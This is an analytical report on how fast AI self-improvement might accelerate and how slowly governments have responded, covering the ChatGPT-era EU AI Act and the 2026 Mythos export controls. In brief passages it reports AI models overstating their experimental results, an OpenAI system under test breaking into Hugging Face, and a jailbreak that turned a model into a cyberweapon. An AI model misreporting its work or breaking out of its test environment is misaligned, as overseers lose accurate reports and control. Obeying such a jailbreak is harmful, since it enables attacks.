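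This ratio applies to a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask how much a slightly better model adds to research today. On their central assumptions, an acceleration would sustain itself if one more ECI point raised research productivity by at least 15%.

They then compare this threshold with what companies report. Anthropic's models gained 16 ECI points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. When the earlier model came out, there was no clear evidence that AI sped up engineers. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff said AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of the 15% threshold. To reach it, the same 16 points would have had to make researchers more than nine times as productive.

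The true figure is probably below 9%, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. In METR's *Notes*, the researcher Thomas Kwa argues that coding agents make individual Anthropic researchers more than twice as productive. An exact doubling would be a gain of only about 4% per point.

The threshold is just as uncertain. If software improves tenfold each year and the other assumptions hold, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain per point to rise as models become more useful for research. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coding tools had grown a hundredfold in six months.

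The calculation is therefore weak evidence that a self-sustaining acceleration had not begun by mid-2026, and it provides little evidence about 2027. Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July METR note with the same title as the paper. They discuss several bottlenecks that could cause an acceleration to fade, but they do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

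### How long a takeoff might last

In a 2023 model for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Davidson measured takeoff as the time between AI that could perform 20% of cognitive work, weighted by economic value, and AI that could perform all of it. The median estimate was about three years. Davidson thought the step from there to superintelligence would probably take less than a year.

Davidson and Houlden's 2025 study considered how fast AI would progress through better software alone once AI had fully automated AI research. They estimated about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress at recent rates would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years' worth would. By these estimates, an abrupt speedup is likely once AI does all the research, but it would most likely bring forward only a few years of progress.

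The AI Futures Model, which a group of forecasters uses to predict when AI will reach milestones, puts more weight on research taste, the ability to choose good problems and experiments and draw the right conclusions. Before recent test results, it gave a 51% chance that improvements in taste alone could make each round of progress faster than the last, and a median date of mid-2030 for superintelligence. When Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, put their own measurements of taste into the model, the chance rose to 88% and the median date moved to late 2028.

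A substitution based on one set of eight tasks moved the forecast date for superintelligence about a year and a half earlier, which is a good reason to be careful with such models. Jaffe and Sherburn call the substitution naive because it assumes that their tasks represent research at the leading companies and that the recent trend continues.

### Tests of AI doing AI research

TasteVal tries to measure skill at choosing experiments separately from programming skill. The AI system under test decides which experiments to run and interprets the results, while another AI system, the same in every trial, writes the code. The goal of each task is to get the best possible score on a problem such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. A trial can use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100, a specialised AI chip.

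Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, including people who had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two experts attempted each task with the same coding system and the same budget, but without AI help designing experiments. The best attempt on each task became the standard. If an expert needed 40 hours to reach a score and a model reached it in 20, the model was twice as efficient.

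Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost. The efficiency of leading models had doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. This is direct evidence that AI can ease the shortage of computing power, because choosing experiments twice as well is worth as much as running them in half the time.

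Final scores improved much more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months from 2023 to 2026 with no sign of acceleration. The two findings are consistent if progress on a task is fast at first and then flattens out. A model that ends only slightly ahead of an expert may have passed the expert's final score long before its time ran out. Efficiency is the right measure for a company that wants the same results sooner, but final scores are more relevant to whether AI can find something that people would not have found.

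Epoch AI tested invention more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to devise a training method as good as one that humans had recently developed and the models had not seen, and gave them thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better but still fell short, even though they had already been exposed to the method.

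Epoch AI's result is compatible with TasteVal's, because Claude Opus 5.5 is newer than the two models that failed and the tasks were different. In TasteVal, a model can improve its score step by step, because the problem is well defined and each experiment shows whether the model is getting closer. Developing a new training method may require an idea that looks unpromising until most of the work is done.

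AI agents have also done badly on more open-ended tests. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a study in which agents were given the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars of computing power. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two papers are too few to show how often agents would fail at such work.

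AI also has difficulty judging other people's plans. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers largely agreed. Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for human researchers. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with what researchers later published. The models chose broad directions similar to the researchers' but were far behind on concrete approaches. Both tests treat human preferences as the right answer, so they would penalize good ideas that people had missed.

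Spending money on AI models doesn't yet produce steady progress, even on a problem with a clear score. The news round-up *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* summarises a METR test on the public contest to train a small language model quickly. With up to $10,000 each, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 improved the record by 1 to 1.5%, and two older models made no real progress. People had already put an estimated $250,000 worth of work into the contest, so the easy improvements were probably gone. The test didn't include the newest models or people working with AI.

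Inside the companies, people and AI work together, and the reported gains are larger. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were adding about eight times as much code per day by the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In its comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Lines of code are a poor measure of discovery, since AI can write long programs that add little. Still, the direction of these results agrees with TasteVal.

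Together, the tests suggest that AI had become very good at the parts of research where a computer can quickly check the result, but remained unreliable at the rest. This is enough to speed up progress, but not enough for a takeoff without people unless nearly all the important work can be checked this way.

### Current forecasts

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on technology, concluded in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026) that AI might abruptly speed up its own development. Earlier in the year, Patel had thought superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away, but now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was AI's sudden progress in mathematics. Mathematics is an unusually favourable case, however, because checking a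 proof requires no experiments.

Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, was more sceptical in a debate on Patel's podcast two weeks later. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Even this forecast leaves a serious possibility of an intelligence explosion within about two years.

Others are forecasting nearer milestones:

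- Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic.
- METR lists a simple model from February 2026 that predicts 99% automation of AI research in about 2032.
- FutureSearch, a forecasting company, put the chance that Google DeepMind would report crossing one of its own thresholds for automated AI research by late 2027 at about 30%.

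These dates are not predictions of when a takeoff will happen. Clark's forecast, for example, could come true without any acceleration if the successor took as long to build as models built by people and was no greater an improvement than they were.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume that this automation will lead to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on tasks with checkable answers and its results on open-ended ones. They think the pace of AI's effects will depend mainly on how fast people and organisations change. A hospital, for instance, has to retrain staff and settle who is responsible for mistakes before a better diagnostic system changes much.

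This argument is strong for the economy as a whole but weaker for dangers that need few people to cooperate, such as a cyberattack or an AI system escaping its developer's control.

### Warning time on each view

If Bostrom or Yudkowsky is right, there would be no time to write a new rule after a takeoff starts, since even the EU's urgent laws took almost two months on average. Any useful warning would have to come earlier, from evidence that AI was approaching the point where it could improve itself without people.

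Patel's forecast has that run-up lasting about two years from late 2026. Erdil's median date leaves well over a decade, but Erdil also gives a one-in-five chance that it will be only about two years. Christiano's view is the most favourable for institutions that rely on experience, because weaker systems would cause visible changes and smaller accidents for several years first. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's view implies years of warning for changes that spread through the economy, but gives much less assurance of warning for harm that a single laboratory's system could cause.

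Institutions could also fall behind if research sped up for years without any explosion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. To illustrate, they imagine history running ten times as fast, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. At that rate, the six years between the fission papers of April 1939 and Hiroshima would have been about seven and a half months. People would still think and talk at their usual speed, and official schedules would not shorten by themselves. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, must announce advisory committee meetings at least 15 days in advance.

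The most direct evidence for an abrupt takeoff would be progress that kept speeding up at a company whose staff and chip supply had stopped growing. Companies are unlikely to run that experiment on purpose, so the next best evidence is the gain in research productivity per ECI point. A rise from 9% to well above 15% would favour an abrupt takeoff, while a level or falling figure would favour a gradual one. Forethought suggests that leading companies should report their generation times. If the time between major training runs fell from months to weeks, one of the main limits on the speed of AI development would be weakening.

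Repeating Epoch AI's test with new unpublished methods would show whether AI was learning to invent as well as to optimise. If models matched the human gain each time, much of the case for a lasting bottleneck would disappear. Christiano's view also implies that the economy should grow far faster than usual before AI becomes far better than people at research. If AI systems became extremely capable at research while economic growth stayed ordinary, that would count against his view.

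A faster trend, such as those that followed the breaks of 2024 and 2026, isn't enough to show whether AI could abruptly speed up its own development. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds that the feedback from AI improving AI can become strong enough to amplify itself before any acceleration is visible. It also finds that progress can be rapid without feedback that strong, for example because people have found better methods. Forethought adds that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an intelligence explosion, because the strength of the feedback may change later. Most of the evidence that could help answer the question, such as how companies divide their computing power between experiments and AI systems that do research, is still unpublished.

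## How fast governments have responded to AI advances

AI hasn't gone through a takeoff, so evidence of how quickly governments would react to one has to come from smaller advances that surprised them. Two have clear enough dates to measure how long governments took to respond: OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in 2022 and Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

### ChatGPT and the EU's AI Act

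OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The European Commission had proposed the EU's AI Act about 19 months earlier to deal with technologies such as facial recognition, as the newsletter writer Parekh (2026) recalls in *AI*. The draft sorted AI systems by purpose, with strict rules for uses such as hiring and policing. ChatGPT fitted this scheme badly because it had no single purpose.

In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed separate duties for developers of general-purpose models. Negotiators agreed on a version of them that December, and the AI Act entered into force in August 2024. The duties applied from August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only a year later. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in August 2026.

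Other governments acted sooner.

| Date | Days after ChatGPT's release | Step | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 March 2023 | 120 | Italy's data protection authority orders OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data | Emergency use of an old power |
| 15 August 2023 | 258 | China's rules on generative AI take effect | New rules |
| 30 October 2023 | 334 | President Biden orders developers of the largest models to report safety tests | Old power from 1950, used in a new way |
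| 2 August 2025 | 976 | EU duties for general-purpose models apply | New law |
| 2 August 2026 | 1,341 | The Commission can enforce those duties | New law |

The EU therefore took about two years and eight months to respond, or three years and eight months if a rule counts only once someone can enforce it. The lag would be longer if measured from 2020, when OpenAI gave outside developers access to GPT-3, an earlier model with some of the same abilities.

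The EU was slow even though its lawmakers could amend a bill already before them, which spared them the years of preparation a new bill usually needs. China's regulators issued their rules without going through the legislature and finished in under nine months.

The two quick Western measures didn't last. OpenAI blocked Italian users, changed its privacy notices and age checks, and restored their access within a month. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before the EU's duties began to apply.

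None of this shows that ChatGPT came too fast for institutions to react, because its release caused no disaster that an earlier law would have prevented. But by the time the law covered models like it, the time horizon of the best models had grown from seconds to hours.

### How large a jump Mythos was

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and described it as a leap in finding software flaws and writing exploits (programs that take advantage of those flaws). The company considered the model too dangerous for general release.

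Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into an index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the straight-line trend since early 2025 (with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The smallest jump that AI Impacts records is roughly 17 times as large as Mythos Preview's lead.

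Most of the benchmarks test exploiting flaws, and Epoch AI is much less sure about the skill of finding them. Organisations that used Mythos Preview reported far more flaws than before. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on them.

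The best evidence for this doubt comes from curl, a widely used and unusually well-checked program. Its developers had reportedly already scanned it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. The security company AISLE also found that some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a known flaw is easier than finding a new one.

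The UK government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests, which it reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model solved 73% of expert-level security puzzles. No model had solved any puzzles at that level before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network, which the institute thinks would take a person about 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

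The simulated network had no defenders, and Mythos Preview faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, poorly protected systems once it had access to them. The model failed a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment, but Epoch AI reports that the version Anthropic gave its partners completed it in three of ten attempts.

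The final version of Mythos Preview was clearly better than GPT-5.5 at writing exploits. Some people had thought Anthropic was exaggerating, because GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview on several tests and had been released without causing a catastrophe. Epoch AI finds that part of the disagreement came from the tests. Some had used an early internal version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and others were too easy to separate the two models.

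### Reactions to Mythos

| Date in 2026 | Days after the announcement | Step | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 0 | Anthropic restricts the model to selected defenders | Company's decision |
| 7 April | 0 | Two members of Congress draft a bill on safety testing | Proposed law |
| 21 May | 44 | Trump postpones an executive order on testing before release | None |
| 2 June | 56 | Trump signs a weaker order | Voluntary scheme |
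| 12 June | 66 | The Commerce Department restricts Anthropic's two newest models | Emergency use of an old power |
| 26 June | 80 | OpenAI limits the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request | Informal request |
| 30 June | 84 | The Commerce Department lifts its restrictions, and access starts to return the next day | End of the emergency measure |
| July | 85–115 | Illinois enacts a law on large AI developers, effective in 2027 | New law |
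| 2 August | 117 | The EU's enforcement powers begin | Law of 2024 |
| Early August | About 120 | The White House finishes its framework but doesn't publish it | Voluntary scheme |
| 16 September | 162 | The Commission's president promises talks with AI companies on the pace of development | Talks |
| 23 September | 169 | AI executives brief the UN Security Council | Talks |
| 4 December | 241 | Congress has three major bills on advanced AI, none of them law | Proposed law |

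Anthropic itself responded fastest. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to large technology firms and more than 40 other organisations so they could repair their software first. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* notes that the programme seemed to leave out the main makers of equipment for power grids, water treatment and factories, where security updates are hardest to install.

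The White House took eight weeks to respond. A *New York Times* report of 21 May, reposted in Barsh's *Neither Can Be Trusted*, describes officials and banks worrying that enemies of the United States could use future models to find and exploit flaws. Trump postponed the first executive order that day because he did not want to threaten the country's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). The order he signed on 2 June cut the proposed period of government testing before a model's release from 90 days to 30 and ruled out any compulsory licence for new models. Just Security points out that the president could not lawfully have created such a licence without relying on an existing statute or getting a new law from Congress.

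Ten days later, the Commerce Department found a statute to use.

### The June export controls

On 9 June Anthropic launched Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos with added safeguards for general use. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours.

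Rozenshtein (2026) concludes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the department most likely used powers from a 2018 export law. That law lets officials impose a licence requirement on a company immediately by letter, without the public comments that a normal rule needs. Officials had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model. It is far from clear that using a model over the internet counts as an export. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought the existing law didn't cover it.

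The two sides disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards) that made the model usable as a cyberweapon. He said Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a narrow trick that revealed a few minor flaws, all already known. According to Anthropic, other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without any trick.

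One official gave *Axios* another reason, which Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* repeats. The official said the model had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks. If so, the order was an attempt to lengthen the warning time by keeping a new capability out of circulation while defenders prepared.

The export restrictions on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 lasted 18 days. Tech Policy Press reports that after about two weeks Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June he lifted the remaining restrictions. This followed a review of national security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026).

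OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it gave access only to a small group of partners. On 8 July *Axios* reported that the administration had approved a full launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that after the action against Anthropic no developer could treat such a request as voluntary. Companies had to follow a framework that was still unpublished when Conner (2026) wrote *The Many Open Questions* in mid-October.

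The response lag for Mythos is either 66 days or still growing, depending on what counts as a response. A binding measure was in force 66 days after the announcement, but it covered two later models, relied on a doubtful reading of an old law and ended within three weeks. Congress had passed no law on advanced AI by 4 December, nearly eight months after the announcement. The magazine *Transformer* reported that month that the three main bills would each let the government block dangerous models.

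### How much notice outsiders had

People inside an AI company see a new ability first. Epoch AI distinguishes an early internal version of Mythos Preview from the much stronger one that partners received on 7 April, so Anthropic had a chance to watch the ability grow before the announcement.

Governments sometimes get access to AI models before the public does. Since 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI have let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, test their models before release, according to the James Madison Institute. In the weeks before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic worked with the US government, the UK institute and private testers, who together spent thousands of hours trying to break its safeguards. The Commerce Department still intervened three days after the launch because someone had found a weakness that seemed new. Early access lets officials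 prepare for the abilities they test, but it can't reveal every way to misuse them.

The June order's 30 days are also short compared with official procedures. That is enough time to fix a web browser or warn the banks, but not to write a law. Even the EU's urgent laws take longer on average.

US states have set their own deadlines for AI developers to report safety incidents. Quartz reports that the White House wanted a uniform national policy instead of separate state rules, and that the states have largely ignored that preference. California's law, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, as The Paypers reported in November 2026.

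The 72-hour and 15-day deadlines both start from an incident, so a company could train a model far more dangerous than any before it and have nothing to report under them if nothing had gone wrong. Another part of California's law comes closer to requiring a real warning. It makes large developers regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in models they use internally. Both states passed their laws before Anthropic announced Mythos, so neither law was a reaction to it.

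### How long before rivals catch up

A company can restrict its own model, but others will eventually build one as good. The time this takes is part of what Toner calls the adaptation buffer. This buffer matters most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, stresses that developers lose control of a model once its weights are public. The Commerce Department could make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 in an evening, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied.

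The best open-weight models are Chinese. IAPS cites an estimate that Chinese models are seven months behind American ones in general ability, and infers that they could match Mythos by November 2026 or sooner.

That inference assumes that Chinese developers could repeat the jump as well as follow the trend. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend, so on trend, American models would have reached its level around November 2026. Developers who stayed seven months behind the American trend would reach that level around June 2027. A jump by one company can therefore give defenders more time, provided that the company holds the model back and its rivals don't make the same jump.

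Rival developers may well make similar jumps in capability. GPT-5.5 was already ahead of trend in April. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI able to cripple governments and businesses was months rather than years away. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Chinese and Japanese models had caught up faster than intelligence agencies expected. Even so, the White House left open models out of its AI framework. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a lobbyist who thought a voluntary scheme was never the right tool for Chinese models.

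Seven months is a short time to install the repairs. In a survey of 150 organisations that run industrial equipment, cited by IAPS, only 15% installed security updates at least once a month. In most sectors, updates came quarterly or less often. An organisation that updates every three months would have two chances, perhaps three, to install the repairs before a rival model arrived.

Attackers can also use a published repair to find the flaw it fixes. IAPS reports that the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its use in an attack fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours by April 2026. The most recent figure probably exaggerates the change, because it can include only flaws that attackers have already used. A flaw disclosed in March 2026 and first exploited two years later wouldn't be in the average yet. But even several weeks would be too short for an organisation that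 updates its software four times a year.

### Whether governments were too slow or too hasty

On 27 September 2026, the *New York Times* published "As A.I. Accelerates, Governments Are Increasingly Being Left Behind", based on more than 20 interviews with lawmakers, technologists and policy experts. According to Parekh's summary, the newspaper found that policymakers have seldom been so far behind a technology. A British member of Parliament told the newspaper that governments think in years, not weeks or months.

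The article's details about Congress and the EU support this. Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte drafted their testing bill on the day Anthropic announced Mythos. Five months later, it and dozens of other bills were stalled, and the chairman of the responsible House committee expected no vote until 2027. Associated Press' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) describes the same inaction while the industry itself was asking for rules, so lobbying against regulation can't fully explain it.

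The European Commission appointed the AI Act's scientific panel on advanced models only in June 2026, and its AI safety unit has about 40 people. The Act largely exempts research and testing before a product's release, so when an OpenAI system under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, that summer, it was unclear whether the Act applied. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month.

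Most other responses were speeches and meetings. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen promised to bring AI companies together to discuss how public authorities could help them control the pace of development (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*). A week later the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic spoke to the UN Security Council, where OpenAI's Sam Altman warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI" (Hendrix, 2026, *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI*). Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would reject any "globalist" scheme to control the technology. In October members of the European Parliament broadly supported international cooperation, including with China, but were split over how strictly to regulate AI at home (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and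 Abroad*).

Others complain that Washington did too much. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors sell their models abroad. Anthropic argued that if every narrow jailbreak led to a recall, companies would have to stop releasing advanced models almost entirely. The James Madison Institute thinks developers could agree to share models that have important new abilities a few weeks before release, which would need no new law. It fears that any administration would use a stronger power for political ends.

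In June, there was already some reason to suspect that politics had influenced the export controls. The Defense Department had been trying since February to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities. The 66 days between the announcement of Mythos and the export controls may therefore partly reflect a dispute between Anthropic and the administration. But the Center for American Progress, a strong critic of the administration, accepts that the controls may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

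The White House and the Commerce Department responded in about two months, while US agency rules for other technologies have often taken years. They did so by skipping most of what slows rulemaking, including public comments, published criteria and a clear legal basis. As a result, the policy kept changing. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the approach volatile and says it undercuts safety efforts worldwide. Transformer supports government oversight of dangerous models but objects that officials acted after the release and without an agreed threshold for what was too dangerous.

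The absence of a major attack could mean that the danger was small or that Project Glasswing and the delays gave defenders enough time, so it doesn't show whether they overreacted.

Mythos arrived in April 2026, but if AI had stayed on its old trend, a model like it would have arrived around November. That seven-month jump was far too small for AI Impacts to count, yet it was enough to make the US government improvise. The jump explains only part of the trouble, because Congress still hadn't passed a law after seven months with the model as a warning.

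## What warning times governance should plan for

Officials preparing for more capable AI don't know whether they will have three years or three months to respond to the next dangerous ability. Planning around the most likely date is risky because forecasts can change much faster than preparations. In surveys of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues review, the median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. A ministry that had timed its preparations to the 2022 forecast would have lost 13 years of expected preparation time within a year.

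Sarma and colleagues suggest treating AI as defence planners treat a war over Taiwan or an attack like 9/11. Planners may never agree on how likely such events are, but they prepare for them because they are plausible and would do enormous damage. This approach helps a government decide what to prepare for, but not how fast it has to respond. To work that out, it needs a rough distribution of warning times to compare with how long its own measures take.

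### The chance of being too late

The needed response comes too late when the warning time, W, is shorter than the time the response takes, R, both measured from the same credible signal. Planners therefore need to estimate the probability of this, P(W < R).

A simple model treats both times as lognormal, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. This suits durations because they can't be negative and a few last far longer than the rest. If W and R are also independent, then

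P(W < R) = Φ((ln m_R − ln m_W) ÷ √(s_W² + s_R²))

m_W and m_R are the median warning and response times, and ln is the natural logarithm. The spreads, s_W and s_R, are the standard deviations of the logarithms of these times and measure how uncertain each time is. With a spread of 1.0, the true value lies within a factor of 2.7 of the median about two times in three. Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve below a point x standard deviations above its centre. Since Φ(0) is 50%, the response is late half the time when the median warning and response times are equal.

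As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose a planner gives gradual AI progress a 70% chance, with a median warning of 36 months, and abrupt progress a 30% chance, with a median warning of 4 months. The spreads are 1.0 for warning and 0.7 for response. If a new law takes a median of 30 months, the formula gives Φ(−0.15), or 44%, for gradual progress and Φ(1.65), or 95%, for abrupt progress. The overall chance that the law is too late is

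0.7 × 44% + 0.3 × 95% ≈ 59%

An emergency order that takes a median of three months would come too late in about 2% of gradual cases and 41% of abrupt ones, or 14% overall. Abrupt progress accounts for almost 90% of that overall risk.

A single estimate of warning time misleads. On the same numbers, a measure that takes 12 months would be too late 37% of the time, even though the median warning time across both cases is about 22 months.

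### How much the assumptions matter

The table shows how the chance of being too late depends on the weight given to abrupt progress.

| Chance of abrupt progress | 3-month response | 12-month response | 30-month response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 25% | 49% |
| 30% | 14% | 37% | 59% |
| 50% | 21% | 50% | 70% |

With these warning times, a 30-month response is late about half the time even if abrupt progress is unlikely. People who disagree about takeoff could therefore still agree that 30 months is too slow for a danger that must be met on time. Their disagreement matters more for the three-month response, whose risk of being late more than triples from the top row to the bottom row.

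Warning and response times may also be correlated. If their logarithms have a correlation of ρ, the expression under the square root becomes s_W² + s_R² − 2ρ × s_W × s_R. A correlation of 0.5 within each case lowers the risk for the three-month response from 14% to 11%, and a correlation of −0.5 raises it to 16%. The risk for the 30-month response stays at 59% either way.

Whether progress is abrupt or gradual matters much more if governments respond differently to each. Suppose an abrupt jump frightens them into using emergency powers within a median of two months, while they still take 30 months to respond to gradual progress. The overall chance of being late falls to 39%, and nearly four-fifths of that now comes from gradual progress, because no single advance seems urgent enough. A jump could instead slow the response, as it did after 1945, when the American nuclear lead made an agreement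 with the Soviet Union harder to reach.

The formula also assumes that every response eventually arrives, but some bills never pass. If a fifth of responses never arrived, the three-month response would fail 31% of the time and the 30-month response 67%. So for a fast measure, the chance that nobody uses it can matter more than a few weeks' delay.

### What evidence can supply

Past cases are most useful for estimating response times. The 30-month median matches the average time for economically significant US rules, and three months is a little longer than the Commerce Department took to act after Anthropic announced Mythos. The spread should perhaps be larger than 0.7, since the 16 rules GAO reviewed took from eight months to almost fourteen years.

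If AI progress is gradual and a danger begins at a known level of ability, a planner can use AI data to estimate the warning time by dividing the remaining distance to that level by the current pace. The 90% acceleration that Epoch AI found in its capabilities index would shorten a 36-month warning to 19 months, and the 30-month law would then be late 74% of the time instead of 59%. But where on the index the danger begins is still largely a judgement.

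How much weight to give abrupt progress and how much warning to expect before it are almost entirely matters of judgement. Forecasters disagree widely about takeoff, and the historical jumps come from technologies that couldn't do research. Planners should try a range of values for both and prefer measures that look sensible across that range.

### Published estimates of lead time

Published lead times measure different intervals. Sarma and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that some credible forecasters, including leaders of AI laboratories, expected AI that could do most economically valuable work within one to four years. They added that annual assessments would be too slow if such systems arrived in the late 2020s. These figures estimate the time until the capability arrives, not until it causes serious harm.

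Estimates of how soon others catch up are mostly shorter. Toner gives a couple of years for cheap hardware, and IAPS cites seven months for Chinese developers. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If he is right, one company can't give society much more than a few months by holding back its own model.

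OpenAI has published a figure that can be used to estimate a lead time. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the passage in which Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities once pretraining loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's best model in November 2026 had a loss of 0.732. At the pace that Cotra and Denain measured after February 2026, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four. At the earlier pace, the same progress would have taken 1.5 to 2.5 years.

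The recent pace may not last, particularly if it came from a backlog of delayed research. Pachocki also writes, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". The calculation therefore gives only the time until a chart reaches a certain value, and some of the abilities that arrive at that point may be harmless. Still, the estimate of a few months is close to the median warning in the abrupt case above, and it is based on a company's own measurements.

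Estimates of takeoff imply even less time for individual decisions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines a tenfold acceleration in which President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer a Soviet ultimatum.

### Advance powers

A government is more likely to react in time if it responds faster or gets more warning. The surest way to respond faster is to settle the legal questions beforehand. The SEC issued new circuit breakers five weeks after the flash crash because it already had authority over the exchanges. In the illustration above, a five-week response would be too late only about 5% of the time.

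*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a federal law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and would limit how fast companies can use AI to improve AI. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Amodei also suggested letting the government block training or releases. Congress has not passed such a law. The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September, but it does nothing to stop a company that leaves it.

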